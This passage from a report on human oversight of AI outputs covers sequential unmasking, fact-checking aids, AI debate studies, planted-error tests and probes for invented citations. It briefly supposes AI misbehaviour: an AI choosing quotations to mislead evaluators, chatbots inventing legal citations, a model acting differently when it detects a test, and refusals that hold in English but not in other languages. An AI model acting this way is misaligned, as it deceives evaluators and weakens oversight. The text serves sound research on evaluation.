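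In that experiment, reported in *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* (2022), Dror, Wolf and colleagues sent four cases of death from a single gunshot wound to 252 people who work in death investigation. Everyone saw the same autopsy photographs. Some also received a background story and scene photographs that pointed to suicide, while others received a version that pointed to homicide. Half of the groups saw the autopsy first and half saw the background first, and participants gave a verdict after each stage. The background changed 45.4% of the verdicts when it came second, compared with only 16.3% for the autopsy when it came second.

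Participants who judged the autopsy first ended up following the background story more closely. With the suicide story, 68% of their final verdicts were suicide, compared with 45% among those who read the story first. With the homicide story, 80% were homicide, compared with 59%. People may simply give more weight to whatever they see last. Nearly half of the answers were missing, so these percentages are rough, but the pattern was the same for both stories.

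Relying on the background information wasn't necessarily a mistake, since it's often impossible to tell from a wound who fired the gun. Sequential unmasking still records what the autopsy alone suggested, so a reviewer can see how much the background information changed the verdict.

Critics of withholding context argue that context helps examiners make more accurate decisions. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a reply by Bill Thompson, who modelled what happens when examiners accept weaker evidence of a match after learning irrelevant details. This can greatly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. Context can also lead people to count the same evidence twice. If a confession persuades an examiner that two prints match, a jury that hears about the confession and the match will treat them as separate evidence. Likewise, if an evaluator rates an answer highly because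 earlier raters did, the new label will wrongly look like an independent vote.

An evaluator could apply sequential unmasking to the deposit question by researching the law and recording an answer before reading the chatbot's. An evaluator who is rating a text has to see it, but a developer can hide the model's name, other people's ratings and any automatic score until the evaluator has recorded a rating. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) cites research in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to decide before seeing it.

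The first judgement has to be informed. Recchia and colleagues' participants also judged first, but before doing any research, and they still became more confident in wrong answers. However, people may stick to even an informed first judgement when the AI is right, as the experts in *EduPanel* usually did.

Judging first takes more work, because the evaluator has to do the task as well as check the output, and it is impossible if the evaluator can't do the task. It also doesn't help when the wrong assumption is about the output itself. For example, an evaluator who thinks a section number in the answer shows that the chatbot looked up the law will still think so after judging first.

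### Showing evidence instead of verdicts

In a study at Google DeepMind, Jain and colleagues tested which kinds of AI assistance make people better at checking facts. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model, and asked online workers whether each was accurate. An AI fact-checker that searched the web judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and individual workers were right 75.1% of the time.

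The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how much the runs agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the workers was right 71.3% of the time. Using the workers' verdicts on these sentences and the fact-checker's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

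In the next experiment, Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of AI help with no help. The table shows individual workers' accuracy on the same 280 difficult sentences for four of the ten conditions.

| What workers saw | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Clearly worse than with no help |
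| Two opposing cases, each with a verdict | No clear change | No clear change |

Search results with quotations were the only kind of help that clearly raised accuracy overall. When workers also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they tended to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong.

The value of a verdict depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose that showing it raises accuracy by 15 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 23 points when the AI is wrong. If the AI is right 60% of the time, the gain and the loss cancel out:

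0.60 × 15 − 0.40 × 23 ≈ 0

If the AI is right 90% of the time, the same verdicts raise overall accuracy by about 11 points. A developer who tests an assistant on typical items could therefore conclude that verdicts help a lot, even if they don't help on the difficult items that most need human judgement.

A later round with quotations raised the accuracy of the combined system to 91.3%, but practice probably explains part of that gain. Workers from earlier rounds could take part again, and when Jain and colleagues tested more practised workers without help, the combined system reached 90.3%. By then, quotations no longer made a clear difference, so they may mainly help beginners. Showing these workers everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, made them less accurate.

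Quotations chosen by an AI could mislead evaluators if every source repeated the same mistake, or if the AI deliberately chose quotations to support a false claim. In this study, the quotations did no measurable harm even when the AI's verdict was wrong, perhaps because the search had turned up useful sources anyway. Checking evidence is also slow; workers in these experiments got through about 14 sentences an hour.

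Sending people only the items on which the AI is unsure saves time, but then nobody sees the AI's confident mistakes. Based on the percentages, the fact-checker made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them in sentences that no person would check. Experts in the workshops run by Faas and colleagues found it more rewarding to concentrate on borderline grades than to check every grade, but that approach has the same weakness. A developer can find out how much this weakness matters by also sending evaluators a random sample of the AI's confident verdicts.

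### Hearing arguments for both sides

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human evaluator decides between them. Each system may point out flaws in the other's answer that the evaluator wouldn't have thought to look for.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, with 34 people who held mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether a claim was true, had a three-round conversation with either two debaters or a consultant, then judged the claim again. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the consultant. Unlike in open consultancy, the researchers chose the consultant's side at random, so it argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

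| Participants | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptics | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

People with mainstream views were 15.2 points more accurate after a debate than after a consultation. For sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

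Among people with mainstream views, debate did better than consultation because fewer of them abandoned a correct answer. They switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultations. Debate was no better at correcting their mistakes, since they switched from wrong to right in about 15% of each. People of either view who were wrong and very confident corrected themselves in 33% of debates and 42% of consultations, although that difference could be chance.

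The comparison with consultancy depends on how often the consultant is right. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that participants reached the right answer 84% of the time when the consultant argued for it, and 37% of the time when the consultant argued against it. If people reacted the same way to a consultant that was right 75% of the time, their accuracy would be

0.75 × 84% + 0.25 × 37% ≈ 72%

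That is slightly better than the 70% they achieved with debate. But they would still approve most of the consultant's mistakes, which oversight is meant to catch.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports a trial that deals more directly with wrong structural assumptions. The trial covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, and had 507 participants across five conditions. About half the participants began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Someone who believes this will tend to misread more specific claims, for instance by taking a crash in 2000 for a failed test flight.

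After participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about one specific claim, their accuracy on that claim rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a gain that is unlikely to be due to chance. Accuracy after consultancy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group had more room to improve because it started below the 50% expected from guessing, and its final score alone is not clearly better than guessing. However, another group read debates and then discussed the claims with one another, and their accuracy had already risen from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion. Together, the two groups' results suggest that debate has a real but modest benefit.

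After the debate, participants scored 58.4% on a different question about the same topic. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the correction carries over to related claims. The result could easily be due to chance, so it is still unclear whether a debate changes the general belief or only the answer to one question.

How researchers combined the judgements also mattered. Discussion after the debate added nothing, but a vote weighted by each person's confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Across two of the conditions, participants who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all participants. Confidence doesn't always indicate accuracy, though, as the question about Pennsylvania's capital showed.

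Jain and colleagues tested a version of debate that gave workers two opposing cases, and it neither helped nor harmed them. It was a weak version, since workers couldn't ask questions, nobody had trained the model to argue both sides, and workers had to read twice as much text as with any other kind of help. Any version of debate takes longer than reading one answer. Rahman and colleagues' participants spent about 11 minutes on each claim.

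Evaluators can't rely on debate to correct a false assumption that both debaters share with the judge. A debater will expose the assumption only if it can recognise the mistake and exposing it helps its side. Suppose two chatbots argue about the tenant's deposit and each cites a section of the housing act. The judge assumes that both looked up the law. Neither debater gains by pointing out that chatbots can invent section numbers, because that would weaken its own case too. They will argue about what the sections mean, and the judge may never ask whether the sections exist.

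Two copies of one model may also have learned the same mistake about the law, in which case the copy defending the true answer has to argue for something it treats as false. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold, at least when the judge is another model, so that copy could be at a disadvantage.

Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges instructed to hold either a true or a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a false belief were right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. When most of a panel held the false belief, a majority vote preserved the error, and increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not reliably help. Following an instruction to believe something is different from believing it, so this is weak evidence about people, but the pattern is the same as in the panel of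 raters who share an assumption.

### Planting errors to see who notices

A developer can use known-answer items to estimate how many mistakes evaluators miss. Changing the order of information, the kind of help or the number of sides doesn't provide that estimate. The developer takes outputs that someone has checked independently, puts errors in some of them and mixes them all into the ordinary work. Evaluators later learn which errors they missed. The test works best if evaluators can't tell which items are planted. They can still consent to it, as in the fingerprint study by Dror and colleagues, where participants agreed in advance to a test without knowing when it would happen.

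Suppose that 100 of 1,000 items contain planted errors, and a rater accepts 60 of those 100. The rater caught 40% of the planted errors, and with a sample of 100, the true catch rate for errors of this kind is probably between 31% and 50%. The developer chose to plant errors in 10% of the items, so that percentage doesn't estimate how many of the other 900 are wrong. The 60% is the share of planted errors that the rater missed, not the share of accepted items that are wrong.

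To estimate how many of the other 900 are wrong, the developer also needs to know how often the rater rejects correct items. Let c be the share of wrong items the rater rejects, f the share of correct items the rater rejects, and e the share of items that are wrong. Then

share rejected = c × e + f × (1 − e)

If the rater rejects 108 of the 900 items, or 12%, very different conclusions are possible:

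| Wrong items rejected (c) | Correct items rejected (f) | Items that are wrong (e) | Wrong items accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 30% | 162 |
| 40% | 5% | 20% | 108 |
| 40% | 12% | 0% | 0 |
| 20% | 5% | 47% | 336 |

Including items that are known to be correct would settle the value of f, and so decide between the first three rows. It wouldn't rule out the last row, in which naturally occurring errors are harder to spot than planted ones. That could easily happen, since Beck and colleagues' online workers caught most of the wrong digits but missed most of the errors that could be spotted only by understanding the rules on emissions. A developer who planted only wrong digits would greatly overestimate how well the workers check reports.

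Developers also can't plant an error they don't recognise. If they too assume that precise citations are real, the test will include no invented citations, and every evaluator who trusts citations will pass. Real mistakes discovered in some other way, such as by a lawyer looking up the act, are therefore especially useful.

The developer should get evaluators' consent to hidden tests in advance, because some may otherwise object that the tests are unfair. Some may also object that the tests waste their time. The test items in this example take up a tenth of the work and produce no new labels, but without them the developer wouldn't know how far to trust the other nine-tenths. Feedback may also show evaluators that they miss more errors than they think. The developer should keep changing the kinds of errors planted, or evaluators may learn to spot only those.

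Known-answer items become harder to make as AI improves. Jain and colleagues expect reliable answers from experts to become harder to get, and think there may already be no good way to get them in some areas, such as moral reasoning. A developer can sometimes get around this by adding an error to something that works. For example, a programmer who breaks one line of a thoroughly tested program knows where the error is, even if they couldn't have judged the whole program by reading it. But this method produces only the kinds of errors that someone thought to add.

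### Experimenting on the system

An evaluator can also test an assumption about an AI system directly. To find out whether a precise citation shows that a chatbot looked something up, an auditor could ask it 100 questions about housing acts that don't exist. If it cites a section number in 35 answers, a section number alone is poor evidence of a search. The auditor should decide before the test what result would count against the assumption.

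A clean result would be less conclusive. If the chatbot invented no citations in 100 independent tests, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, since a chatbot that invents them 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing every test:

0.97^100 ≈ 0.05

A single invented section number is enough to refute the assumption that the chatbot can't give one without looking it up. Critics could fairly object that nobody asks about imaginary laws in normal use, so the test doesn't measure how often ordinary answers contain invented citations. An auditor who wants to know that would need a random sample of real questions and someone to look up each citation.

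Experiments require access to the system and enough runs to separate a pattern from chance. The results may apply only to the version and settings tested. For example, a chatbot that invents citations without web access might not do so with it. A capable model might also detect that a test is artificial and behave differently.

The auditor also has to doubt an assumption before designing an experiment to test it. Someone who assumes that a model will refuse a request in every language if it refuses in English has no reason to try the request in Welsh. Asking people who work in other languages to propose tests could help, as long as they don't make the same assumption.
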